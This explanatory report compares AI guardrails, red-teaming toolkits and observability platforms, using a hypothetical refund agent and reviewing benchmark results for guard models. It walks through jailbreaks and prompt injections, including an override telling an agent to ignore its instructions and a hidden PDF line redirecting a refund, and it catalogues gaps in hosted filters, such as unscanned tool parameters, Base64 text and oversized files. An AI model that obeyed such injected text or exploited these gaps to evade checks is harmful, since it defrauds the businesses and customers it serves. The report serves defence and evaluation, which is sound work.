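# AI guardrails, red-teaming toolkits and observability platforms: what they detect, how well they work and what they miss

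## What are these tools, and what is each meant to do?

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements, for people who have to rely on that evidence. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, and people in cyber security and quality management also use it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. The firm that develops the system, the firm that deploys it or an outside specialist can do this.

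Companies that deploy language models use three kinds of software to control, test and monitor them. A guardrail is software around a model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs and can block or change them. A red-teaming toolkit generates attacks on an AI system, sends them and scores the results. An observability platform records what the system does in use, makes the records searchable and scores them.

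Red-teaming toolkits and observability platforms provide evidence of how a system behaved, the first under attack in a test and the second with real customers. A guardrail mainly provides protection rather than evidence, so anyone relying on it still needs somebody to show how often it works. Buyers cannot take such proof for granted. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government put the British assurance market at over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion in 2024, and said the quality of what they sell is "currently unclear". It also cited a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools, a broader class of product, may use metrics that could cause harm.

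### One request, from email to refund

An online shop might use an agent to handle its customer-service inbox. An agent is a language model that can change things outside the conversation by calling tools. This one can read emails, look up orders and issue refunds. The shop is hypothetical, but OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* also uses a refund agent to illustrate guardrails.

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for her $38 back. The shop's software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions (mostly the refund policy), her email and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to look up order 4417. Ordinary code runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt, showing that she paid $38 and the order was delivered on Saturday. The model then outputs a request for a $38 refund, the code issues it, and the model writes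 the customer a short reply. The whole process takes three calls to the model and two to tools.

The model receives everything in this exchange as text, including the shop's policy, the customer's complaint and the order record. Generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains, so anyone whose text reaches the model can try to give it instructions.

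The shop uses the red-teaming toolkit before customers can use the agent. It sets up a test copy of the agent with made-up orders and a refund function that moves no money. The toolkit sends this copy hundreds of hostile emails and reports which ones worked, and the shop's developers fix what they can and run the test again. They also have to decide what counts as a weakness. The developers of garak, an open-source toolkit, write in its *garak* entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools that a security weakness in one context may be no problem in another. For a kettle shop, an agent that discloses a stranger's home address is a much more serious problem than one that can be persuaded to write in an odd style. NIST cautions that evaluations capture a model's vulnerabilities at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time, money or luck would find, so a clean report does not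 guarantee that the agent is secure.

The guardrail runs while the cracked-kettle request is being handled. It can check the email before the model sees it, the order record when the lookup returns it, the refund request before the code executes it, and the reply before it is sent. The shop decides what happens when a check flags something. The security company Check Point, whose product screens text for other firms' applications, explains in *Guard API Endpoint* that its service returns a flag, and the customer's own application then blocks the interaction, warns the user or raises an internal alert. A shop that only logs the flags will detect problems without stopping them, which may be sensible for the first two weeks.

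An action-level control is a rule, enforced in ordinary code outside the model, that limits what an agent may do. The shop's refund function might refuse to pay out more than the customer paid, and hold any refund above $200 for a member of staff. These rules apply whatever text has reached the model, so they don't depend on judging that text. OpenAI recommends a similar approach, in which developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The system then pauses or calls in a human before a risky tool runs. OpenAI's examples include large refunds.

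The observability platform records during the request and is most useful afterwards. It stores the kettle case as a trace, the record of one run, made up of spans, one for each step such as a model call or a tool call. Suppose the agent had also told the customer that she has 60 days to return goods, when the policy allows 30. The lookup, refund and email all succeeded. An AI feature can fail like this with no application error, as Imoh (2026) explains in *What Is AI Observability?*. During such a silent failure, the dashboards still show healthy services because every request completed. The trace lets a developer see which text the model had in front of it when it got the number wrong, but it doesn't help customers who have already received the wrong answer.

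### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The agent's 60 days was an honest mistake, if a model can make one. Much of what guardrails and toolkits deal with is deliberate.

A jailbreak is user input written to make a model break its own rules. For example, someone could email the shop, ask the agent to play a character with no restrictions, and get back a page of abuse to post online under the shop's name. This could embarrass the shop even though no money is taken.

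A prompt injection diverts the model from its assigned task. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the model instructions directly, as in OpenAI's diagram, where a user tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send a $1,000 refund. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions sit inside material that the agent reads while working for somebody else. Suppose a customer emails a shop about order 4417, and the shop's agent opens the order record, where couriers can add delivery notes. One note tells the agent to forward the customer's details to an outside address. NIST observes that a third party mounts indirect attacks and that the victim is often the system's primary user, as in this example. Injected instructions can also arrive through web pages, retrieved documents, tool responses and even tool descriptions, according to Check Point's *Prompt Defense*.

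These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. NIST treats jailbreaking as a technique that attackers use in both direct and indirect injections. Email blurs the distinction further, because a customer may forward a message that somebody else wrote, and the type of injection then depends on who added the malicious line. Asking what the agent could do once diverted is usually more useful to the shop. NIST similarly advises designing the system on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people can and will produce malicious output.

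### Three rates

Most of the evidence about these tools is reported as one of three percentages, which are easy to mix up. The figures here are made up for the shop example.

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that a tool flags. If the shop tests its guardrail on 200 hostile emails and the guardrail flags 180, the detection rate is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags. If the guardrail also flags 100 of 10,000 ordinary complaints and queries, the false positive rate is 1%.

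A guardrail that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 emails in a week and 20 are hostile. The guardrail should catch about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 9,980. Only about 15% of the roughly 118 flagged emails would be real attacks. If the shop blocks flagged emails automatically, most of the people it turns away will be customers. If staff check each flag, most of their reviews would be of harmless emails. The share of false alarms rises as attacks become rarer, even if both rates stay the same.

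The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts counted as successful, so it depends on what counts as success. Suppose the toolkit sends 1,000 hostile emails to the test copy, and the guardrail stops 900. Of the 100 that get through, the model ignores 70 and follows 30. The refund function's own limits block 20 of those 30, so ten improper refunds go out. The ASR is 10% if success means getting past the guardrail, 3% if it means the model follows the email, and 1% if it means a refund goes out.

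| What the tester counts as success | Successes out of 1,000 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The email got past the guardrail | 100 | 10% |
| The model agreed to the refund | 30 | 3% |
| The test system paid out | 10 | 1% |

All three figures describe the same test, and a vendor or a critic could truthfully publish any of them. A low figure may also be less reassuring than it seems, because the rate is per attempt and it is easy to send many emails. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, somebody who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one payout (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to scale.

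### Who makes them

The table sets the three kinds side by side. Several of the open-source projects also have a paid edition.

| | Guardrail | Red-teaming toolkit | Observability platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The text or action at each point where the shop installs it | The test system's responses to the attacks it sends | The steps that the application records: prompts, model calls, tool calls, timings, costs |
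| When it acts | During the request | Before release, and again after changes | Recording during the request; search and scoring mostly afterwards |
| What it can do about a problem | Block it, change it, or flag it for the application or a person to handle | Report it, so that developers can fix it | Show where it happened and raise an alert; it cannot undo the action |
| Open-source products | NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI, LlamaFirewall | Promptfoo, garak, PyRIT | Arize Phoenix, Langfuse, Opik |
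| Commercial products | Check Point AI Guardrails, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Mindgard, SPLX | LangSmith, Splunk Agent Observability |

These names were current in November 2026, according to three lists from the directory Agent Security Index: *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) and *Agent audit & observability*. The directory checks entries against vendors' sites and public code repositories. It may earn money from labelled featured listings, but it says nobody can pay to change the order.

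Older articles often use these products' former names. Check Point AI Guardrails was Lakera Guard, F5 AI Guardrails was CalypsoAI, and Splunk Agent Observability was Galileo. Promptfoo kept its name and open-source licence when it became part of OpenAI. LLM Guard, an open-source scanner that is still sometimes recommended, is a bigger problem for buyers than a changed name because its maintainers archived it in July 2026. Agent Security Index notes that LLM Guard's documentation now describes it as no longer developed or maintained. The code is still available, but nobody is updating it against new attacks.

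### Where the three kinds came from

Each grew out of an older trade, and each trade had a gap where language models are concerned.

AI observability developed from two older kinds of monitoring. Banks, insurers and retailers had for years used predictive models to score loans or pick out suspicious payments, and they learned to watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as current customers become less like those in the training data. IT departments had tools for monitoring their computer systems. Those tools are fairly mature, as Whiting (2026) notes in *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)*, but they were designed to detect failing servers, faltering applications and overloaded networks. They don't detect a fluent email that gives the wrong returns policy.

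Guardrails draw heavily on content moderation. Forums and social networks had long used word lists and classifiers to screen users' posts, and OpenAI still suggests a moderation service that looks for hate speech, harassment and violence as one layer of defence. But a prompt injection need not be offensive. A polite request to send the refund to a different account would pass any test for abuse, so guardrail makers had to add detectors for attempts to give the model orders.

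The toolkits come from software security, where testers have always attacked systems to find flaws before attackers do and have used scanners to automate the dull parts. Ian Webster, who led language-model engineering at the chat service Discord and later Promptfoo, found the scanners available there outdated, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. A conventional scanner looks for faults in code. The shop's refund function may have no such fault and still pay out $1,000 when the model calls it.

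The three lines of business are now merging. Cisco sells a product that red-teams models and enforces guardrails, according to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, and it also owns Splunk, which has an observability platform. The security company CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Fiddler, which does observability and guardrails, and Dreadnode, which simulates attacks. Combining these tools has practical advantages. CrowdStrike plans to feed the weaknesses that Dreadnode finds into the security recommendations of its own agent-protection product, Deutscher (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. A customer would also have one contract and one dashboard, but would be buying the guardrail and the test of whether it works from the same company.

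## How does a guardrail decide what to block?

A guardrail applies a test to text or a proposed action and returns a verdict. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe the basic verdict as allow or block, with a stock refusal replacing a blocked answer. Most products use one or more of five designs: fixed patterns, small text classifiers, language models acting as guards, programmable libraries and action-level controls.

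The cracked kettle from order 4417 can serve as a test for all five. Suppose the customer attaches a damage report this time, a PDF that she downloaded from a site posing as the courier's. Near the bottom is a line in tiny white type, a polite request to send the refund to a bank account that isn't hers. The agent opens the PDF with a tool, and the line enters the prompt with the rest of the report. If the model follows it, the agent will request a refund for the right order and the right amount, but to the wrong account. The refund function's existing rules, which cap refunds at the price paid and hold anything above $200, would let the $38 refund through.

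### Patterns and rules

A rule looks for text in a known format. To find a card number, the guardrail scans for a run of 13 to 19 digits, allowing for spaces and hyphens. It can then apply the checksum built into card numbers, which about nine in ten random strings of digits fail. The rule reports whether it found a match and where, so the software can mask the digits and let the rest of the text through.

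Wang and colleagues give similar examples for phone numbers and email addresses, along with keyword lists for harmful content. Rules take little compute, and a developer can see exactly why one fired, but they miss attacks that use words not on the list.

The kettle email passes because the PDF contains a bank account number, which a card-number rule doesn't match, and none of the stock phrases that a keyword rule might include. The shop could add a rule for bank account numbers, but it would also block honest customers who send their own.

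### Small text classifiers

Meta's Prompt Guard is a guard model, a separate machine-learning model that classifies text as allowed or not. Meta built it by further training mDeBERTa, a small language model suited to labelling text, on examples of safe and unsafe inputs. Prompt Guard gives each piece of text a score for roughly how strongly it resembles the attacks in the training data. Ordinary code then blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

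Because the score depends on learned patterns, a classifier can catch wordings that nobody listed. Wang and colleagues add that it needs substantial training data and that developers can retrain it as attacks change. Some simpler detectors use a statistic instead. A perplexity filter, for instance, uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is. It exposes attacks that end in strings of gibberish but does little to detect those written in fluent sentences.

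The threshold determines which emails the classifier blocks. These made-up figures assume the same weekly post as before, with 20 hostile emails among 10,000.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks missed per week | Ordinary emails flagged per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% | 8 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 2 | about 100 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 6% | fewer than 1 | about 600 |

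Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches one or two more attacks a week and flags about 500 more ordinary emails. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm an attack does and what happens to a flagged email. Every threshold involves this trade-off, although a better classifier catches as many attacks while flagging fewer ordinary emails.

Suppose the classifier gives the hidden line a score of 0.35 because it reads like a normal remark about payment. A threshold of 0.5 would let the line through, while a threshold of 0.2 would block it along with many genuine emails from people who have changed banks.

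### Language models as guards

Larger guard models do the same job with more language understanding. Meta's Llama Guard checks the user's prompt together with the model's response, classifies the text as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, names the category of harm. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and WildGuard are models of the same kind. WildGuard checks at once whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

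Some of these models check text against a written policy, which the developer puts in the guard model's prompt alongside the text. The developer can then change a rule by editing the prompt instead of collecting examples and retraining the model. Others write out some reasoning first. SelfDefend, for example, summarises what the user seems to want before judging whether the request is a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues find that such guards explain their verdicts better than smaller classifiers do, but need much more computation.

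*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a library of past attacks. The system compares an incoming prompt with stored jailbreaks and takes a similarity score from the three closest matches. If the prompt passes, the system checks it against summaries of known attack strategies, and later compares the reply with stored examples of bad replies. When the output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system saves the prompt for future comparisons.

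A guard model with only general harm categories would probably pass the damage report, which contains no violence, hatred or abuse. One with the shop's refund policy in its prompt has a better chance of flagging it, provided the policy says that refunds go back to the original payment method. But that model is still reading text that an attacker wrote, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that guard models are open to prompt injection too.

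### Programmable libraries

A programmable library gives developers places to attach checks and lets them decide what each check does. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has five types of rail:

- Input rails inspect the user's message.
- Dialog rails steer the conversation, for instance by sending certain questions to a scripted answer.
- Retrieval rails filter documents that the application has fetched for the prompt.
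- Execution rails cover what goes into a tool and what comes out.
- Output rails inspect the reply.

Guardrails AI packages its checks as validators. Each validator tests one property, such as whether the output is in the right format or mentions a competitor, and the developer chooses what happens if the output fails. The library can ask the model to try again, repair the output, remove the offending part or raise an error.

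How well a library protects the shop depends on which checks the shop's developers attach and where. *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, includes sample code that checks an agent's incoming message, the parameters of each tool call before it runs, and each tool's result. The parameter check sends text values to Amazon's guardrail service and skips everything else, so a refund amount stored as a number would go unchecked. The bank account number would probably be text, but a content filter has little basis for flagging a string of digits on its own.

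AWS also suggests adding ordinary code, such as lists of permitted values, which would help the shop more. A check before the refund call could look up the order and compare the two accounts.

In June 2026 Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, an open format for attaching such checks to agents built in any framework. It has five checkpoints, covering input, the model, stored state, tool execution and output. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) describes the controls as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result, but lists classifiers and language-model judges among them. The software may always run these checks at the right moment, but their verdicts are still model estimates.

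### What the hosted services leave unchecked

Microsoft, Amazon and Google each sell guardrails as a service for other companies' applications. Microsoft says Azure Prompt Shields uses classification models to detect attacks. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google Model Armor also screen text for attacks, and customers can adjust their settings. Model Armor also detects card numbers and other sensitive data. All three vendors document gaps, several of which affect the kettle email.

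Prompt Shields separates attacks in the user's own message from instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. For the damage report, the shop would need a check on what its PDF tool returns. Microsoft offers that check only in preview, and only for agents built in its Foundry Agent Service. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model. If the shop has given the agent its own guardrail, it completely replaces the model's, so it would have to include the check. An optional feature called Spotlighting re-encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy, but it has no effect on agents. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the company trained and tested the detector in eight languages, and quality may vary in others.

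Bedrock Guardrails checks what goes into and comes out of the model. AWS states that tool parameters pass through unchecked unless developers add their own checks, and that outside data can influence an agent before the guardrail evaluates it. Developers using Amazon's InvokeModel interface must also tag user input to show the filter what to examine. Without tags, the service filters no prompt attacks, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests leaving search results from trusted sources untagged. If a shop treated customers' attachments as trusted too, the filter would skip text that needs checking.

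Model Armor can extract and scan the text of a PDF, so it would at least examine the damage report. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, it checks each prompt and response separately, without the conversation history, so it would miss an attack that is recognizable only when several messages are read together. It doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64, doesn't cover audio or video, and scans only the first 256 web links in a text.

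Vendors also use the same setting names in opposite ways. In Model Armor, "High" flags only content that is almost certainly a violation, while in Bedrock it selects the strongest filtering, so copying the setting from one product to the other would have the reverse of the intended effect. Prompt Shields returns only true or false. For false alarms, Microsoft suggests logging detections instead of blocking them, but its compatibility table lists the log-only setting as unavailable for agents.

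### Action-level controls

An action-level control checks a proposed tool call against rules written in ordinary code. For the shop, the simplest version is one line in the refund function that rejects any refund to an account other than the one that paid for the order. Progent and CaMeL, two research systems, extend the idea to agents whose tasks vary too much for a developer to write every rule in advance.

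Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the model wants to pass to it. When the agent proposes a refund, the software collects the rules for the refund tool and tries those that forbid calls before those that allow them. The first rule whose conditions match decides the outcome, and if none matches, Progent blocks the call. It can then end the run, ask a person or, by default, return an error message so that the agent can carry on with the rest of the task. A rule for the shop might allow a refund only when the order is 4417, the amount is at most $38 and the account is the one on file. The hidden line changes the account, so no rule matches and Progent blocks the refund.

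A language model drafts Progent's rules from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the drafting model proposes permission to read email and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the Slack name, another update limits posts to that name. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require a new permission to send email.

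A drafting model that reads untrusted text could fall for that instruction, so Progent doesn't let it grant permissions on its own. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) the set under the proposed one, a logic solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

holds, that is, whether every call allowed under the new policy was already allowed under the old one. If so, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, from a person or from a setting that the customer chose. In Shi and colleagues' tests only 6% of updates needed approval.

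The guarantee is only as strong as the starting policy. If the first draft allowed refunds to any account, the attacker's account was permitted from the start. Progent also assumes that the user's request is honest, which is reasonable for a personal assistant but less so for a shop that takes email from strangers. The shop should therefore write its most important rules by hand as fixed policies, which Progent applies first and which later updates cannot override. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises writing rules by hand as error-prone.

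CaMeL, designed by Debenedetti and colleagues, controls where data may go. It splits the work between two language models, as Tallam and Miller (2025) explain in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as the PDF, and returns values in a fixed format. Every value carries a label recording where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, a policy function for that tool checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

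For the kettle, the shop's trusted instruction might be to refund the order if the damage report confirms the damage. The privileged model writes the plan without reading the report, so the hidden line cannot add a step to it. If the attacker's account number still ended up in the refund call, its label would show that it came from an attachment, and the refund policy could reject it. The hidden line could still affect the result of the damage check. If the report falsely said the kettle was broken, the shop might issue a refund, though only to the customer's own account.

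In Narisetty and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much input and output text. Developers also have to rebuild their agent around CaMeL, whereas they can add Progent between an existing agent and its tools. Most published results for both systems come from tests that use attacks chosen in advance.

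Neither system protects against every attack the PDF could contain. Progent wouldn't stop a hidden line that told the agent to give the customer a fraudster's phone number in its reply, because it doesn't handle attacks that only change the agent's text. Tallam and Miller identify a similar gap in CaMeL, where an agent summarising a document could repeat a hidden instruction to a person who then acts on it. The shop would still need a text guardrail on the agent's replies.

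### Why a text classifier cannot tell whether a refund is authorised

Suppose a shop receives the same message from two people: "My old card has closed, so please send the refund to this account instead." One has changed banks, and the other has broken into somebody else's email account. A classifier that reads only the wording has to give both messages the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them, however good it is and wherever the shop sets the threshold.

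The facts that separate the two cases are in the company's records and policy. The order record shows who bought the kettle and how they paid, the payment system shows whether the shop has already refunded them, and the policy settles whether a refund may go to a new account. Narisetty and colleagues describe prompt injection in an agent with tools as "an authorization problem, not a content problem". They compare it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers dealt with that by setting the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, so the text could no longer act as a command. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, so Narisetty and colleagues argue for enforcement outside the model.

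In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the observability company Coralogix, also argues that giving an agent information should not give it permission to act on that information. Coralogix puts a policy check between the agent and its tools. The check might allow a read-only query, require approval for a change and block a destructive action. Assaraf sells such controls, but the distinction between information and permission doesn't depend on his product.

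Giving a guard model the order record and the refund policy would narrow the gap, but the shop would then be using a language model to compare two account numbers, which ordinary code can do exactly. Code can't check whether the kettle was really cracked, because no record shows it. A customer who lies about the damage and asks for $38 back on her own card therefore passes all five designs.

### Delay and failure

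Wang and colleagues measure a guardrail's delay as the average response time with it minus the average without it. The kettle request has six natural places for a check: the email, the order lookup, the order record, the refund request, the refund result and the reply. Opening the PDF adds two more. If each check took 80 milliseconds, running all eight in sequence would add about two-thirds of a second. A guard model that took one second per check would add eight seconds. Comparing two account numbers adds no noticeable delay.

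Vendors use several methods to shorten the wait. Bedrock evaluates an input against all of a customer's policies at the same time, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway between applications and models, starts the model request before its input check finishes and cancels the request if the input fails. The delay from checking outputs is harder to hide from users. Bifrost, another gateway, collects a whole streamed answer before checking it, so a customer in a live chat has to wait for the full reply instead of watching it appear.

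A guardrail can also crash, lose its connection or take too long. The application then has to either fail open, which means continuing without the check, or fail closed, which means stopping. Failing open keeps the shop running but gives attackers a reason to overload the guardrail, while failing closed interrupts customer service whenever the guardrail fails. The shop might reasonably answer questions about opening hours without the check and hold refund requests until a member of staff can review them.

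Developers need to decide explicitly what happens when a guardrail check fails. The AWS sample code turns the service's response into safe or unsafe but has no branch for a request that fails or times out, so the outcome depends on the surrounding software. A guardrail can also miss content without any request failing. Model Armor skips files larger than 4 MB, according to Google Cloud, so an application that treats the lack of a warning as approval would let a larger PDF through unchecked. Google Cloud also says that detection becomes less accurate when a text exceeds a filter's length limit, and that the service returns no error.

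Model Armor's blocking mode also depends on the customer's software, because the service returns a verdict and the calling application has to stop the request. A rule inside the refund function is harder to skip, because every refund has to go through that function.

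## How well do guardrails perform on fixed tests?

A fixed test is a list of prompts that stays the same however the guardrail responds. The tester labels each prompt as harmful or harmless, runs it through the guardrail and counts the verdicts that match the labels. Anyone with the list can repeat the test on another product. Fixed tests don't measure how a guardrail performs against attackers who try again after a refusal.

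Many testers report an F1 score. It combines the detection rate, which they usually call recall, with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

A guardrail's F1 score depends partly on the share of test prompts that are harmful. If a third are harmful, a guardrail that flags everything has a precision of 33% and a detection rate of 100%, for an F1 of 50%. If 57% are harmful, the same guardrail has an F1 of about 73%. An F1 score therefore means little without the false positive rate.

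### Ten guard models and 1,445 prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models that anyone can download, most of them from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI. The test had 800 harmful prompts from public jailbreak collections, 500 harmless ones from a public set of conversations, and 145 written for the study, of which a guard should refuse 135. Young also lists 100 harmless prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, but the totals only add up without them.

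Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B came first, judging 85.3% of all prompts correctly. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
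| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable because more than a third of the public prompts are harmless, against 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that blocks little scores higher on the public set. This difference explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop on new prompts. Young's totals imply that it blocked 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives about 90% and 29% to 36%, so it did become much worse at detecting attacks, at least for these prompts.

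The last column covers only 145 prompts, so each score in it has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Qwen3Guard's drop is far larger than that, but Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's gap of 6.5 points is within the margin. Young recommends ranking guards mainly by the size of this gap and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B may be a better choice where new attacks are likely. This seems a poor way to choose, because a guard that guessed at random would show no gap, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was right on only about half of the prompts in either set.

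Two guardrail models sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1% of its responses and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard in 13.6%. In response to a request for an example of fake news, one wrote a complete article. An application that expects "safe" or "unsafe" would then have no verdict, and would have to allow or block the prompt by default.

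### What counts as an attack

Young wrote the new prompts to sound professional or sympathetic, and acknowledges that this may have favoured styles of attack that were expected to work. Some are plainly suspicious, such as a request for ways to get round multi-factor authentication. Others are mild, such as a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. In another, a customer who has missed a 30-day return window says her grandmother has died and asks for a refund.

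A kettle shop would regularly get emails pleading for a late refund, and most would be honest. Young's scoring treated allowing them as an error, although they fit none of the harm categories that Llama Guard and similar models look for. Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, so they were applying a consistent standard, but it differed from the one the developers had used to train the guards.

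Guardrails built to stop jailbreaks also miss many real prompt injections. Wang and colleagues tested five such set-ups on 203 injections from a public collection. Llama Guard let through 91% of them, WildGuard 66%, and the best, a version of SelfDefend, 51%. These would therefore be the wrong kind of detector for a shop trying to catch the hidden line in its customer's PDF, however well they scored on jailbreaks.

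### Why familiar prompts inflate the score

Contamination means that test material is in a model's training data. A guard model trained on a test prompt and its label can reproduce the label without having learned anything that would help it detect a new attack.

Suppose a guard detects 60% of attacks that it has never seen, and half of the attacks in a test were in its training data. If it gets all of those right, its measured detection rate is 80%. In general, if *c* is the share of test attacks that the model has memorised and *d* is its detection rate on new ones, then

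measured detection rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *d*

The developers may have trained the guard directly on the public collection. The collection may also have been in the web data used to train the underlying language model. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's account of its own benchmark, acknowledges that well-known prompt-injection datasets "almost certainly" appear in the training data of every modern detector, including the vendor's own.

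Near-copies have a similar effect. Many public jailbreaks reuse a few popular templates, so a guard can recognise the template even if it has never seen the exact prompt. In tests by Chang and colleagues, Meta's Prompt Guard caught every attack based on two well-known role-play templates, but only about a third of those that another language model had written and refined for the test. It caught none of the attacks encoded in Base64.

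One check is to test a detector on a whole dataset that was left out of its training. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fomin which found that the usual method, splitting the same datasets into training and test portions, can inflate AUC by up to 8.4 points. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt.

Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's fall in Young's test, but Young says that the data can't prove it. The new prompts were also subtler than the public ones, and some tested for things outside the guards' categories. Separating these causes would take new prompts of the same type and difficulty as the old ones. Researchers have done this for school mathematics, where swapping a public test for a private equivalent cut some models' accuracy by up to 13%, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should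 Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). The comparison with jailbreaks is loose, but it suggests that memorisation alone is unlikely to explain a 57-point fall.

Neves and colleagues, who were building a competing detector, reported that a detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 100% on a test that overlapped with public data and 0% on another. They treat this as evidence of memorisation, but the tests had only 50 and 200 prompts. The second test also consisted of direct requests, harmful and harmless, whereas protectai-v2 is designed to detect attempts to give a model new instructions, which may explain its score of zero.

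A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if it comes from the same sources. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* covers 14 models and 79,331 samples, but the samples all come from four public datasets.

### Larger tests and newer models

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is one of the largest comparisons of guardrails. It pools 40 datasets, five of them new, and includes prompts in French, German, Italian and Spanish as well as English. Bassani and Sanchez found that a general-purpose language model of similar size, with no special training, performed about as well as the specialised guards.

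IBM's Granite Guardian models later took six of the top ten places on GuardBench's public leaderboard. The best four scored 85% or 86%, while models from NVIDIA and Meta scored between 76% and 82%, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. IBM has an interest in publicising the result, though the leaderboard is Bassani and Sanchez's. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B came third, but it was right on 55.5% of prompts in Young's test. GuardBench reports F1 and Young reports accuracy, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they would give a buyer very different impressions of the model. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which introduces another dataset, criticises GuardBench for inheriting the limitations of the datasets it pools.

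*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of newer guards. It tested 18 models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe. PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1 on prompts at 91.2%, followed by Qwen3Guard-8B at 88.4%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 87.0%. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5%, below the roughly 73% a guard would score by flagging every prompt.

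Young's totals convert to an F1 of about 88% for Qwen3Guard-8B, much the same as in TRACE, and about 35% for Llama Guard 3 8B, compared with 73% in TRACE. The two tests are quite different, and nobody could have predicted from a single result which guard's score would hold up across both.

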